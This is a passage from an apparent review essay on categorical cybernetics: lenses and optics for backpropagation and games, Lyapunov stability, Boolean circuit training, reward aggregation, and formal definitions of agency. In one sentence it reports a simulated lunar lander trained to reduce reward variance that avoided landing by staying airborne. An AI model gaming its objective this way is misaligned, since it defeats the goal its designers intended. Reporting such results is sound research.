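This rule preserves area at every step size. If the step size is below 2, the players circle the equilibrium without spiralling outward. At a step size of 2.5, each update multiplies displacements from equilibrium by −4 in one direction and −0.25 in another, so almost every starting point leads away from equilibrium even though area is preserved.

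Spivak also notes that the construction works even for the potential |q|^(3/2), whose curvature is infinite at zero, because it never requires solving a differential equation. The functor assigns this potential a definite update rule, but under gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, q almost never settles at the minimum. It ends up jumping between about 0.0056 and −0.0056.

The paper's integrators are of the Euler type. Spivak leaves a general treatment of more accurate methods, which evaluate the forces several times per step, to future work. The paper also proves that the 2024 and 2026 frameworks use the same underlying data for the systems they both cover. These data represent a rate of change in one framework and an Euler step in the other. The result doesn't limit how far the discrete path can move from the continuous one. In the adversarial game with a step size of 0.1, a continuous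 path that starts at distance 1 from equilibrium stays at that distance, while the discrete path reaches distance 145 after 1,000 updates.

### Lyapunov functions

Engineers often prove stability with a method that Lyapunov introduced in 1892. A Lyapunov function is zero at an equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system runs. Finding one proves, without solving the system's equations, that a system that starts close enough to the equilibrium stays near it. *A categorical view on the converse Lyapunov theorem* (Mattenet and Jungers, 2023) puts these ideas in categorical terms, and the 2025 papers build on it.

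Ames and colleagues list what a category needs for the method to work. It needs objects that represent time, states and measurements, an ordering of the measurements, and a distance between states. Write ‖x‖ for the distance of a starting state x from the equilibrium, and x_t for the state after time t. The equilibrium is stable if there is an increasing, invertible function α, with α(0) = 0, such that

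‖x_t‖ ≤ α(‖x‖)

for every starting state and every later time. To prove this from a Lyapunov function, one finds functions a and b of the same kind that bound V from below and above. Then

a(‖x_t‖) ≤ V(x_t) ≤ V(x) ≤ b(‖x‖)

and undoing a on both ends gives the required bound. For example, if V(x, y) = x² + 4y², then a(r) = r² and b(r) = 4r², so the state never gets more than twice as far from the equilibrium as it started. The categorical proof consists of these same inequalities, drawn as a diagram in which two paths may differ in one direction instead of having to be equal.

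Ames and colleagues also prove the converse, that every stable equilibrium has a Lyapunov function, under an extra assumption about measurements. They define V(x) as the greatest distance from the equilibrium that the system ever reaches after starting at x. This proves that a Lyapunov function exists but isn't a practical way to find one, because calculating V(x) requires knowing the system's entire future from x.

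In the continuous-time adversarial game, x² + y² stays constant, so it is a Lyapunov function and the equilibrium is stable, although the players never approach it. With simultaneous discrete updates, x² + y² grows, so it is no longer a Lyapunov function. In the two-weight example with a step size of 1.5, no minimum is stable, so none can have a Lyapunov function.

The first paper assumes that the system's solutions are already known. *Categorical Lyapunov Stability II* (Ames, Mattenet and Moeller, 2025) removes this assumption by working directly with the rule for the next state or the rate of change. For discrete steps with update F, the condition is V(F(x)) ≤ V(x). Moeller (2024), in a forum thread that continued into 2025, explains why this matters for a walking robot, whose computer has to check stability repeatedly in real time and can't keep solving the robot's equations.

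Neither paper proves how quickly a system approaches equilibrium, and their definition of stability doesn't require it to approach at all. Moeller wrote in June 2025 that the team had worked out the case where the system does converge but was leaving it for a separate paper. The framework can express a random process, but its definition of a trajectory allows only sequences in which each next state is certain, so it doesn't cover gradient descent with randomly chosen training examples.

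One example in the first paper, the Kalman filter, does have an explicit error bound. The bound relies on an earlier theorem that the filter's update never increases a certain distance between error covariances. For a single quantity whose error variance starts at four times its steady value, the theorem implies that the variance always stays between a quarter of the steady value and four times it. The paper's definition needs a small repair because it treats every possible filter update as a step of time and requires a covariance that none of them changes. No such covariance exists, because one of these updates doubles the state without noise or measurement and so multiplies every variance by four. The argument works if every step uses the same update.

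Later papers extend the method to other systems. *Hybrid Systems as Coalgebras* (2026) covers systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, such as a bouncing ball. *Dynamical Systems as Functorial Realisations of Abstract Evolution Shapes* (2026) replaces the numerical Lyapunov function with a family of neighbourhoods that the dynamics respects. This makes the theorem more general but removes the numbers one could use to calculate a bound.

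### Rates and error bounds for connected systems

A Lyapunov function for each of two systems doesn't guarantee stability once they influence each other. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) addresses this directly, using lenses that carry stability certificates. For a system with state x and input u, the certificate includes a measure S of how far the state is from equilibrium, and satisfies

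rate of change of S ≤ s(u) − κ(S)

Here s(u) limits how much the input can add to S, and κ(S) is how fast S would fall without input. The paper proves that this is enough for local input-to-state stability. Near the equilibrium, small inputs cause only small deviations, and the state returns to equilibrium when the input dies away.

Suppose a draught u affects a room's temperature gap x, so that dx/dt = −x + u, with time in hours. Let S be ½x². Its rate of change is −x² + xu, which is at most ½u² − S, so the certificate holds. It follows that

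x² ≤ e^(−t)x₀² + (largest u)²

where x₀ is the starting gap. If the room starts 3 degrees off target and the draught never exceeds 0.2, the gap is at most about 0.32 degrees after five hours. This gives both a rate and an error bound, but only because someone found a suitable S and κ for this room.

Connecting two such systems requires each one's guarantee to satisfy the other's assumption. Suppose dx/dt = −x + 2y and dy/dt = −y + 2x, and each system assumes its input stays between −1 and 1. Under that assumption, x eventually stays between about −2 and 2, which is too wide a range for the y system's input. The connected system is unstable, since x and y grow without limit if they start at the same positive value. If both 2s are replaced by 0.5, each output eventually stays between about −0.5 and 0.5, and the connected system is stable.

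| Work | Main result about dynamics | Convergence rate | Error bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022) | value improvement is composition | from the textbook proof, not from optics | from the textbook proof, not from optics |
| Capucci and colleagues (2024) | connecting systems agrees with connecting their differential equations | none | none |
| Spivak (2026) | the same for discrete updates, with exact symplectic preservation in closed harmonic systems | none among the main results | none among the main results |
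| Ames and colleagues (2025) | a Lyapunov function implies stability, with a converse under extra assumptions | none | a limit on distance from equilibrium, once V and its bounds are known |
| *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions* (2026) | a certificate implies local input-to-state stability | depends on the κ supplied | depends on the certificate and the size of the input |

These results describe how a system moves once its loss is fixed. They don't limit a trained network's error on new data, as a generalisation guarantee would. With a small enough step size, the two-weight network can fit its one example perfectly by learning to return its input unchanged. If the true rule was to square the input, the network will predict 3 for an input of 3 when the answer is 9. Limiting this kind of error requires assumptions about where the data come from and which functions the network can learn.

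## What the unification has produced that is new

A framework is worth having if it leads people to methods or theorems they would otherwise have missed, even if it guarantees neither convergence nor accuracy. The outputs of categorical cybernetics differ widely in how much they add and can be sorted into four grades.

| Grade | What it takes | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restatement | describing a known method in the new language | backpropagation, Adam, SARSA, Nash equilibrium |
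| Repair | fixing a defect in an earlier formalism | separating agents from decisions in open games |
| Transfer | carrying a method into a new domain | gradient-style training of Boolean circuits |
| New result | proving or achieving something that nobody had reached another way | the proof that policy improvement isn't an optic |

Most of the output so far restates existing ideas. The repairs are improvements, but they mainly help people who already use the formalism. Engineers trained networks with cross-entropy regardless of the 2017 theorem's condition on the error function, because they weren't using the theorem. New results are rarer. The 2025 and 2026 papers on dynamics contain some, although several of these generalise arguments that engineers already had.

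### Training Boolean circuits

The programme's clearest example of transferring a method to a new setting is the training of Boolean circuits, which process bits through gates such as AND and XOR (which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ). Circuits can need fewer resources to run than neural networks, so engineers sometimes train a network and then extract a circuit from it. In *Reverse Derivative Ascent*, Wilson and Zanasi (2021) instead train the circuit itself.

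In arithmetic on 0 and 1 where 1 + 1 = 0, XOR is addition and AND is multiplication. The derivative of a circuit with respect to one input bit is 1 if flipping that bit would flip the output, and 0 otherwise. Training compares the prediction with the label, sends an error of 1 backward if they differ, and flips every parameter bit that receives a 1.

Take a lookup table with one input bit x and two parameter bits, θ₀ and θ₁. It returns θ₀ when x is 0 and θ₁ when x is 1, which as a polynomial is

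θ₀ + (θ₀ + θ₁)x

The derivative with respect to θ₀ is 1 + x, and with respect to θ₁ it is x. When both parameters are 0 and the input and label are both 1, the prediction is wrong. The feedback is 0 for θ₀ and 1 for θ₁, so θ₁ flips and the table gives the right answer.

The theory doesn't fit Boolean circuits perfectly. An AND of a bit with itself returns the same bit, so x·x and x are the same circuit. But the derivative of x·x is x + x, which is 0, while the derivative of x is 1. Wilson and Zanasi therefore calculate derivatives only for "safe" circuits, in which the two wires entering an AND gate never trace back to the same input, and prove that every circuit has a safe equivalent. However, joining safe circuits can produce an unsafe one. Copying a bit is safe, and so is an AND of two separate bits, but copying a bit and then applying AND to the copies combines the bit with itself. The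 reverse chain rule fails in this case, which is a drawback because composition is the method's main attraction.

Wilson and Zanasi tested the training rule on two standard datasets. The first, Iris, has four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. They rounded each measurement to one bit, high or low, and trained a lookup table with an entry for each of the 16 possible patterns. It classified 98.0% of flowers correctly with two easily separated species and 73.3% with all three. The second, MNIST, contains handwritten digits, of which they used only the 0s and 1s. Their model learns a 784-bit mask and answers "1" if fewer than a quarter of the mask's lit pixels are also lit in the image. Its accuracy was 99.2%.

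These results are weaker evidence for the theory than the percentages make them seem. Training a lookup table just stores the last label seen for each pattern, which a program could do without derivatives. In the digit experiment, the program found the derivative by flipping bits one at a time and rerunning the model, because the software couldn't yet convert circuits into safe ones. The 99.2% result therefore doesn't test the compositional derivative. Wilson and Zanasi acknowledge that a new learning method would normally need results on all ten digits, and that they have no explicit loss function from which to derive a convergence guarantee.

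### Software for networks and games

The work on parametric lenses includes a Python library in which the symbol >> composes two lenses. A standard network layer is a chain of three lenses: the first multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, the second adds a constant to each output, and the third applies the activation function. To add a new kind of component, the programmer supplies a function and its reverse derivative.

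Cruttwell and colleagues say that their library constructs a model in a fundamentally different way from Keras. The difference is small for users, since Keras also calculates gradients automatically. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* cites the work as empirical evidence of the lenses' "applicability and performance", but matching Keras's accuracy on handwritten digits shows only that the library, which restates existing methods in working code, calculates gradients correctly.

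The Open Game Engine does something similar for games. *Composing games into complex institutions* (2021) explains that string diagrams of open games can be compiled directly to software, with a guarantee that any composition of open games is another well-typed open game. If a modeller connects a seller who sends a price to a buyer who expects a yes or no, a type checker can reject the connection before anyone runs the model. It can't detect a payoff with the wrong sign, because positive and negative payoffs have the same type.

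Besides the airline-pricing experiment, the engine's uses include modelling a simplified Ethereum staking protocol, in which participants lock up cryptocurrency to help run the network. The Institute for Categorical Cybernetics uses this example to show how a modeller can build and analyse a protocol in parts, which is useful when a designer wants to change one rule and keep the rest. But a game theorist could write out the same game by hand. *Composing games into complex institutions* says that classical game theory, broadly construed, "has no formal limitation that compositional game theory overcomes", and calls the new theory "a representational advance".

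The institute is also developing a programming language in which every program is an optic. In an ordinary language, someone writing a lens has to write two functions and keep them consistent. If they change the forward function to copy a value, for example, they also have to change the backward function to combine two responses. In the new language, a single program would describe both directions. The first post in the institute's series on bidirectional programming covers substructural languages, which restrict when a program may copy or discard a variable. These restrictions make sense for optics because every copy affects the backward direction.

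The design has two layers. Users would write in a surface language with roughly Python-like syntax, similar to the current Open Game Engine, and a compiler would translate it into a smaller kernel language that follows the category theory closely. The kernel would make it impossible to write an ill-typed program. The author first thought this was overkill, but changed their mind after thinking about pattern matching, where a program chooses what to do based on the form of its data. The posts describe a language still being designed, so it is too early to judge it.

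Programmers outside game theory might also want such tools. Suppose a program deletes blank lines from a file and then checks what remains. If the checker finds an error on line 3, the user needs to know that this was line 5 of the original. Deleting the lines is the forward pass, and converting the error's location is the backward pass. The same institute uses dependent lenses for this kind of error reporting. Because these lenses compose, a chain of conversions can report errors by their location in the original file.

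### Categorical deep learning

The work described so far takes a network's architecture as given. In *Position*, Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024) propose using category theory to specify the architecture too. They observe that people describe networks either by the constraints they should satisfy or by the operations that implement them, and argue that deep learning needs one theory that connects the two.

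A two-pixel image shows how a constraint can determine an implementation. Let a layer send (x₁, x₂) to (ax₁ + bx₂, cx₁ + dx₂), and require the same result whether the pixels are swapped before the layer or the outputs are swapped after it. Swapping first gives (bx₁ + ax₂, dx₁ + cx₂), and swapping last gives (cx₁ + dx₂, ax₁ + bx₂). These agree for every image only if a = d and b = c, so the layer has two weights instead of four. A theory called geometric deep learning already derives many architectures from symmetries in this way, including the networks commonly used for images and graphs.

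Unlike symmetries, many steps in an algorithm can't be undone. For example, a program that finds the shortest of several routes discards the others. Gavranović and colleagues therefore replace symmetries with a more general structure called an algebra. An algebra for lists consists of a set of possible results, a starting result, and a rule that combines one more item with the result so far. Starting at 0 and adding each item turns the list 3, 4, 5 into 12. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, has the same form, except that its rule contains weights. The network uses the same weights at every step because an algebra has only one rule. Replacing lists with trees gives another known type of network, the recursive neural network.

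These derivations are restatements, which the paper offers as support for its position, not as new architectures. They do make the theory more constrained than a language in which every network is equally natural. To reach a higher grade, the theory would have to lead to a network that works better than existing ones, or to a useful theorem about networks that geometric deep learning can't provide.

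The idea has attracted money. Baez (2024), in *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists*, reported that four of the six authors worked at Google DeepMind and the other two at Symbolica, a company that the former Tesla engineer George Morgan founded to improve machine learning with category theory. In April 2024, Baez put Symbolica's funding at about $30 million, but warned that a reader couldn't simply study the paper and rapidly start applying category theory. In *Category Theorists in AI*, Baez (2025) wrote that applied category theorists were flocking to AI "because that's where the money is". Machine Learning Street Talk's December podcast with several of the authors, *Making deep learning perform real algorithms with Category Theory* (2025), still presented a "Periodic Table" of neural networks as something category theory could provide.

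### Other ways of combining rewards

The best example of these ideas reaching other machine-learning researchers is *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025), a reinforcement learning paper by Tang, Zhang and colleagues. They cite Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto's work on value iteration and say that Gavranović's work inspired their diagrams. They keep the two-way structure but change what the backward pass calculates.

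In ordinary value improvement with a discount factor of 0.9, the backward pass turns the value v of the next state into r + 0.9v, where r is the current reward. Suppose an agent can choose between a route with rewards 1, 0, 2 and one with rewards 1, 1, 1. The discounted sums are 2.62 and 2.71, so it prefers the steady route. If the backward pass instead takes the larger of r and 0.9v, the first route's value is 2 at the last step, 1.8 at the middle step and 1.62 at the start. The steady route's value is 1 at every step, so the agent prefers the first route.

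For some goals, the backward pass must carry more than one number. To calculate an average reward, it carries the number of rewards and their total, and a final step divides the total by the number. If it also carries the sum of the squared rewards, the final step can calculate the variance too. This makes it possible to optimise the Sharpe ratio, which compares an investment's average return with how much the return varies.

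Tang and colleagues derive a Bellman equation for all such goals and prove that it has only one solution if the backward pass is a contraction under a suitable measure of distance. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto had wanted to equip the whole category of optics with distances, but this proof needs only the condition on the backward pass. The method does not cover goals that need the full list of rewards, such as the median.

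In experiments, the choice of goal changed behaviour, sometimes in unwanted ways. Tang and colleagues trained a simulated lunar lander to maximise its total reward minus the variance. Landing produces a large reward or a large penalty, depending on how well it goes, so the lander avoided variance by staying in the air.

They also trained an agent to divide investments among 11 sectors of the US stock market, using data from 2006 to 2021. Over five runs, their method averaged a Sharpe ratio of 1.12 in the test period, compared with 0.48 and 0.29 for two existing methods. The results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.92, 0.79 and 1.22 respectively. The lead over the better existing method is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

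This is a transfer with a promising experiment, but optics deserve only part of the credit. The derivation relies on fusion, an older functional programming technique that merges a process producing a list with one consuming it. Other researchers had already optimised several of these goals individually. Tang and colleagues add a general method, which the earlier work on optics seems to have helped them see.

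### Uptake by outside authors in 2026

Three 2026 papers by outsiders use the mathematics in very different ways. In *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) study ways to adapt a large pretrained model by training only a few numbers. The best-known method, LoRA, freezes the original weight matrix and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. In the language of Para, this is a reparametrisation, because a small set of parameters determines the weights of the full model.

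The report was produced by directing hundreds of runs of AI agents, under a rule that any categorical construction would be cut unless it explained, classified or predicted something about fine-tuning. Four agents proposed competing frameworks, one of them based on parametric lenses. All three judging agents preferred another of the four, which compares methods by their maps into the space of possible weights. Lenses remained as one layer, which distinguishes methods that act on the weights from those that act on the gradients.

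The atlas classifies 382 methods and includes some new theorems, such as a classification of LoRA's possible starting points. But the most practical results often have simple explanations. A variant called LoRA+ trains B at a higher learning rate than A. Li and colleagues show that, if B starts at zero and the optimiser is an idealised version of Adam, this is exactly equivalent to multiplying LoRA's overall scale by the ratio of the learning rates. Adam's steps don't depend on the size of the gradients, so raising B's learning rate multiplies B by a constant. This argument needs no category theory, and Li and colleagues credit the result to earlier work. The lens layer's main example, which relates LoRA to a method that compresses gradients, also comes from an earlier paper. The atlas makes eleven predictions about real fine-tuning but doesn't yet test them on a real model.

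Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, uses lenses and polynomial functors to compare gene networks with software agents based on language models. Banu claims only that their interfaces correspond, not that they work by the same mechanism. The categorical part prevents certain badly typed connections between agents, but Banu treats whether the connected agents work well as an empirical question.

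One of Banu's theorems concerns designs in which two agents must both approve an action. If each wrongly approves 10% of bad actions and their errors are independent, only 1% of bad actions get past both. If they always make the same mistakes, 10% get through. Banu's bound accounts for the correlation between their errors, but the calculation is ordinary probability. The accompanying software has 1,813 tests, which check the code. The paper's predictions about teams of agents agree only qualitatively with published benchmarks.

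*Compositional Semantic Communication for Physical AI* (Thomas, Saad and Calvanese Strinati, 2026) considers devices such as self-driving cars that send short summaries of their sensor data to a base station. A lens describes the encoding and decoding. Its *get* extracts a meaning from the data, such as "red car on a street", and its *put* changes the data to fit a new meaning, such as "blue car on a street". In simulations, the system had 53% lower latency and used up to 17% less bandwidth than the comparison methods. According to the abstract, these gains come from the game-theoretic method by which the devices choose their encodings.

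The lens seems to contribute very little here. Thomas and colleagues want to weaken the lens laws to allow for noisy channels, so they replace GetPut with a requirement that putting back an unchanged meaning alters the meaning by at most some tolerance. But they keep PutGet exact, which already ensures that the meaning doesn't change at all. The new law is therefore redundant, and PutGet still rules out the noise they wanted to allow.

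### The dispute over usefulness

Sceptics can point out that engineers already had the tools the programme describes. Dynamic programming is decades old, and automatic differentiation packages such as PyTorch and JAX, which Gavranović and colleagues themselves call "indispensable", already compose functions and calculate their gradients. Learning that backpropagation is lens composition doesn't enable an engineer to train any new networks.

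Few results have reached practitioners either. In *Papers Where CT Is Essential For Theoretical Results in AI?*, Pierre R (2025) asked an online forum of category theorists a question from a professor in the field. The professor wanted to know whether category theory was mainly a concise language for AI, or whether any non-trivial results depended on its theorems. James Deikun answered that there probably weren't any important results of that kind, but that this was weak evidence about category theory's potential, because hardly any theory applies to the AI systems people use in practice. Ryan Wisnesky compared category theory to group theory, which applies to any symmetric system whether or not anyone needs it to solve a particular problem.

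In *Applied category theory*, John D. Cook, who writes about applied mathematics, compares category theory with optimisation. Someone who recognises a problem as a certain kind of optimisation can choose an algorithm and know that it will converge, but a theorem from category theory rarely solves a problem in this way. Cook thinks the habits of thought may be more useful than the theory, because they help people notice patterns and inconsistencies. The category theory may then disappear from the solution.

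Generality is another weakness. A language that can express any learning algorithm gives no reason to expect one algorithm to work better than another. For example, almost any algorithm fits the outer lens for reinforcement learning.

The wider field of applied category theory faces similar doubts. *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* (Wolchover 2026), a column for Quanta Magazine, reports that more than 100 mathematicians now work in the field but that "skepticism abounds". Baez and others told Wolchover that they had made no headway in climate science, where existing models work well enough despite being patched together without much rigour. Amar Hadzihasanovic, a category theorist in Tallinn, said it is difficult to persuade modellers to start again from first principles, because they ask how long it will take and the work requires a large investment before it brings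 any benefit.

Wolchover ended up more optimistic than expected, partly because of StockFlow, a program for modelling epidemics. Epidemiologists already draw boxes for groups such as susceptible and infected people, with arrows for the flows between them. StockFlow turns these diagrams into categorical objects, so that specialists can build separate models and combine them. The mathematician Tom Leinster called it "serious stuff", but it hasn't yet spread among epidemiologists. StockFlow is evidence for applied category theory in general, not specifically for optics or for a common theory of learners and players.

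Supporters often reply that abstract mathematics can take decades to become useful. Plus' *From abstract nonsense to essential tool* (2026) describes how category theory has become important in quantum field theory. The chance that the work will become useful later is a good reason to keep funding some of it, but it can't raise the grade of anything produced so far. We are also more likely to remember the abstract theories that became useful than those that didn't. Baez worked on categorical modelling for about 14 years and says the project took off only when a group of epidemiologists and computer scientists joined in. This suggests that progress depends on working with people who have a problem to solve, as well as on waiting.

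A better reply is that correct-by-construction software is itself a result. In the forum thread, Baez wrote that categories are often useful less for theorems than for a software environment, and that the theorems often just show that the software makes sense. By this standard, the Open Game Engine and the bidirectional language are central to the programme. Their guarantees cover only how parts connect, and ordinary typed languages already catch many such errors. A new result here would be evidence that modellers using these tools make fewer mistakes, or finish sooner, than colleagues using ordinary ones.

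Supporters can also point to negative findings, which a language that fitted everything would not have. The proof that policy improvement isn't an optic belongs in the highest grade because it rules something out. It wouldn't surprise anyone who programs reinforcement learning, but it matters to someone designing a language made of optics, because such a language needs another way to improve policies, such as passing the whole value function as data.

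## Whether the framework is a theory of agency

The strong version of the claim that optics explain something about goal-directed behaviour is that parametrised optics capture what all goal-directed systems have in common. A weaker version is that they are a good notation for systems that people already know to be goal-directed.

Capucci and colleagues lean towards the strong claim in the body of their 2021 paper. They call the optic pattern "ubiquitous in cybernetics" and write that, wherever it appears, "we generally find that they form a parametrised family with an objective function". They are more cautious in the abstract, where they propose only that "cybernetic" is "an appropriate name" for the processes the framework can describe. *Composing games into complex institutions* takes the weak view of games, since it claims an advance only in how to represent them.

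The phrase "generally find" summarises examples that the researchers chose. An address book with a view of its phone numbers is also an optic, but it has no goal, and neither do Spivak's particles on springs.

### Where the agent comes from

In a footnote, Capucci and colleagues treat agency as a property of the model. The mathematical reason they give is that every arrow of the Para construction is an arrow of the original category with its inputs arranged differently.

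The heating controller calculates its power from the gain, the target and the temperature reading. Each of the three can be drawn as a parameter or an ordinary input, so there are eight ways to draw the function, all giving the same power. If the reading were the only parameter, the diagram would show the weather as what steers the controller.

Adding a backward pass doesn't distinguish a setting from an input. A layer that multiplies a weight by an input sends back the same two rates of change, whichever of the two numbers the modeller calls the weight. We call the gain a setting because we know that an installer adjusts it. The modeller has to add that fact about the house to the diagram, along with the goal.

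### The triviality argument

A critic can push this further. Capucci and colleagues allow any set of choice-and-context pairs to be a selection relation, the rule for which choices an agent accepts. So take any behaviour x₀ from a set of choices X, let R be the set of outcomes, and define

ε = {(x₀, k) : k is any function from X to R}

This relation accepts only x₀, whatever the context. If X contains "stay" and "roll", and x₀ is "stay", then a rock lying in a field counts as an agent that is satisfied with staying, even in a context where rolling would bring a million pounds.

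Requiring every agent to maximise a payoff doesn't solve the problem, because the modeller can choose the payoffs. A payoff of 1 for staying and 0 for rolling makes the rock a perfect maximiser. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites an even simpler example from research on inferring rewards from behaviour, where a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does.

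McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, turn the argument into a theorem. The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an observer can choose to explain a system by attributing beliefs and goals to it. They describe a system by its inputs and outputs alone, and couple it to an imagined environment that sometimes produces a success signal. A behaviour is optimal if no other behaviour has a higher probability of at least one success. They prove that a behaviour is the only optimal one for some imagined environment exactly when it is deterministic.

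The proof is short. For any deterministic behaviour, there is an environment where the first departure from it makes success impossible, so that behaviour is the only optimum. A random behaviour is a mixture of deterministic ones. If the mixture is optimal, so is each behaviour in it, and the mixture is therefore not the only optimum.

The theorem undermines the hope of recognising agents by some special feature of optimal behaviour. In the mathematical companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. They also say that their framework can't yet rank the possible interpretations, and suspect that limits on memory and computation will matter. For example, suppose a driver without memory has to go straight at one junction and turn at the next, and the junctions look identical.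 Always turning and always going straight both fail. Turning with probability p succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. So the only optimal behaviour among drivers without memory is random, and the theorem's division no longer holds.

### Restrictions that might exclude the rock

The rock's selection relation does not depend on outcomes, so one could require an agent's choice to change when the outcomes do. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a definition of this kind. It uses causal models in which each variable follows a rule, and the rules can depend on one another. A variable is an agent if its rule is always a best response to the other rules under some utility function. It is a non-trivial agent if its behaviour also differs between at least two settings of those other rules.

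The rock and the heating controller both fail this test. If someone replaces the boiler with a chiller, the controller still multiplies the gap by 0.5 and makes a cold room colder. The installer would notice and reverse the sign, so by this test the installer is the agent. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow took negative feedback as the mark of purpose, so by their standard the controller would count as purposeful.

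The definition is also too loose. Under a constant utility every rule is a best response, so any variable whose rule depends on its surroundings qualifies as an agent. A riverbed that carries rainwater differently after a landslide would count as a non-trivial agent with no preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that a constant utility yields no substantive predictions, but their definition doesn't exclude it.

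Sensitivity to outcomes has another drawback for a theory built on composition, because composition can destroy it. If an agent presses whichever of two buttons gives the higher payoff, and we attach a component that gives the same output for both buttons, the combined selection relation accepts that output in every context, just as the rock's relation accepts staying. So the outcome-sensitive relations aren't closed under the operation that Capucci and colleagues use to move goals along optics.

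Robustness to disturbance, a more traditional requirement, is too weak on its own, because even a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an agent more strictly, as a policy that takes a goal as an input and achieves every goal up to some level of complexity, with a bounded failure rate compared with the best possible policy. The marble doesn't meet this definition because it has only one destination. A good heating controller with a target dial could meet the definition for very simple goals, such as 18 or 21 degrees, although the definition based on outcomes excludes the controller.

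The remaining idea is to penalize complicated goals. This has to be combined with a reward for prediction, because a penalty alone would favour the simplest goal, which is indifference to everything. Suppose a mouse goes through 20 junctions, with cheese placed at random on the left or right of each, and turns towards the cheese every time. "It wants cheese" is a short description that predicts all 20 turns. Indifference is shorter, but an indifferent mouse would turn at random and produce this record only about once in a million tries. "It wanted to make exactly these 20 turns" fits perfectly, but it is as long as the record itself and doesn't predict the 21st turn. For the rock, "it wants to stay" is longer than "it stays" and predicts no better.

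Even a predictive test has to exclude goals that the system can't influence. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) considers a stone that can't move at all. Its optimal behaviour and its random behaviour are identical whatever the goal, so without this exclusion the stone would count as optimal for every goal.

Modellers could add any of these conditions to parametrised optics. None of them comes from the optics.

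### Reading a machine as an agent

Another group of researchers, including Capucci, works in the opposite direction. They start with a system whose dynamics they know and ask when an observer may interpret it as an agent.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, do this for decision problems in which the state of the world is partly hidden. An interpretation assigns a probability distribution over the hidden states to each internal state of the machine. When the machine receives an input and changes state, the new distribution must be the one Bayes' rule gives. The machine's outputs must also be optimal for those beliefs and some reward. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as the machine together with such an interpretation.

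A machine could bet on coin tosses by storing a number n, adding 1 after each head and subtracting 1 after each tail, and betting on heads unless n is negative. One observer assumes that the coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and reads n as odds of 2ⁿ to 1 in favour of the heads-biased coin. This reading is consistent because each head doubles the odds under Bayes' rule. A second observer assumes biases of three quarters and one quarter, and reads the same n as odds of 3ⁿ to 1. If correct bets are rewarded, the machine bets optimally on both readings. Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent but not true, so the coin might even be fair. The readings aren't arbitrary, though, since neither would be possible if n never changed.

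Beliefs and goals can also be hard to separate. McGregor and colleagues describe a system that succeeds on its first step with probability 0.9 and then enters situation X, and otherwise enters situation Y. It can't tell which situation it is in, and each requires a different action to succeed. If one success is enough, it should always act as if it were in Y, because in X it has already succeeded. An observer can therefore attribute to it the belief that it is in Y, although it is in X with probability 0.9.

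### A good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby titled their 1970 paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", but they proved this only for regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers every good regulator, using a different idea of what a model is.

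They assume that time moves in discrete steps and nothing is random. The regulator has states X, a function r : X → A that chooses an action, and a function u : X × S → X that updates its state after a sensor reading. The environment has states Y and a function e : Y × A → Y × S that takes an action and returns a new state and a reading. The observer picks a set G of good pairs (x, y). The regulator is good if there is a set R of pairs that is non-empty, lies inside G, and is closed, so that a system starting in R stays in R. For each x, define

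ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}

The observer interprets ψ(x) as what the regulator believes about the environment when it is in state x, and φ(x) as what it wants. By the theorem, R shows that the regulator is good exactly when three things hold:

- the beliefs update consistently, meaning that the new belief set contains every state that the old beliefs, the action and the reading leave possible
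- ψ(x) lies inside φ(x) for every x, so the regulator always believes its goal is met
- ψ(x) is non-empty for at least one x

A simple thermostat, for example, has two states, "heat" and "rest". The room warms by one degree per step in the heat state and cools by one degree per step in the rest state. The sensor reads "low" at 19 degrees or below, "middle" at 20, and "high" at 21 or above. The thermostat switches to heat on "low", switches to rest on "high", and stays in its current state on "middle". If temperatures from 19 to 21 are good, R consists of (heat, 19), (heat, 20), (rest, 21) and (rest, 20), and the system cycles through these forever. In the heat state, the thermostat therefore "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20, and these two temperatures are the belief set for heat. After a step of heating, the room must be at 20 or 21. If the sensor reads "middle", the room is at 20,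 which is in the belief set for heat, and the thermostat stays in that state. If it reads "high", the room is at 21, which is in the belief set for rest, and the thermostat switches to rest.

The thermostat's beliefs depend on the observer's choices. For example, if 18 degrees is also acceptable, the observer can add (heat, 18) to R or leave it out, and the theorem holds either way.

The proof is easy, because a set of pairs and a function from each x to a set of y's contain the same information. The theorem mainly shows that "stays in the good set" and "has beliefs that justify its actions" can describe the same facts, rather than revealing beliefs in regulators. It also applies to a case like the rock, a doorstop, which has one unchanging state and keeps the door open. By the theorem, the doorstop has a model of its environment, with a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues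 call such models trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They leave a measure of triviality for future work.

The proof needs only sets and functions, not optics. The functions r and u form a lens from (X, X) to (A, S), but the proof never composes lenses.

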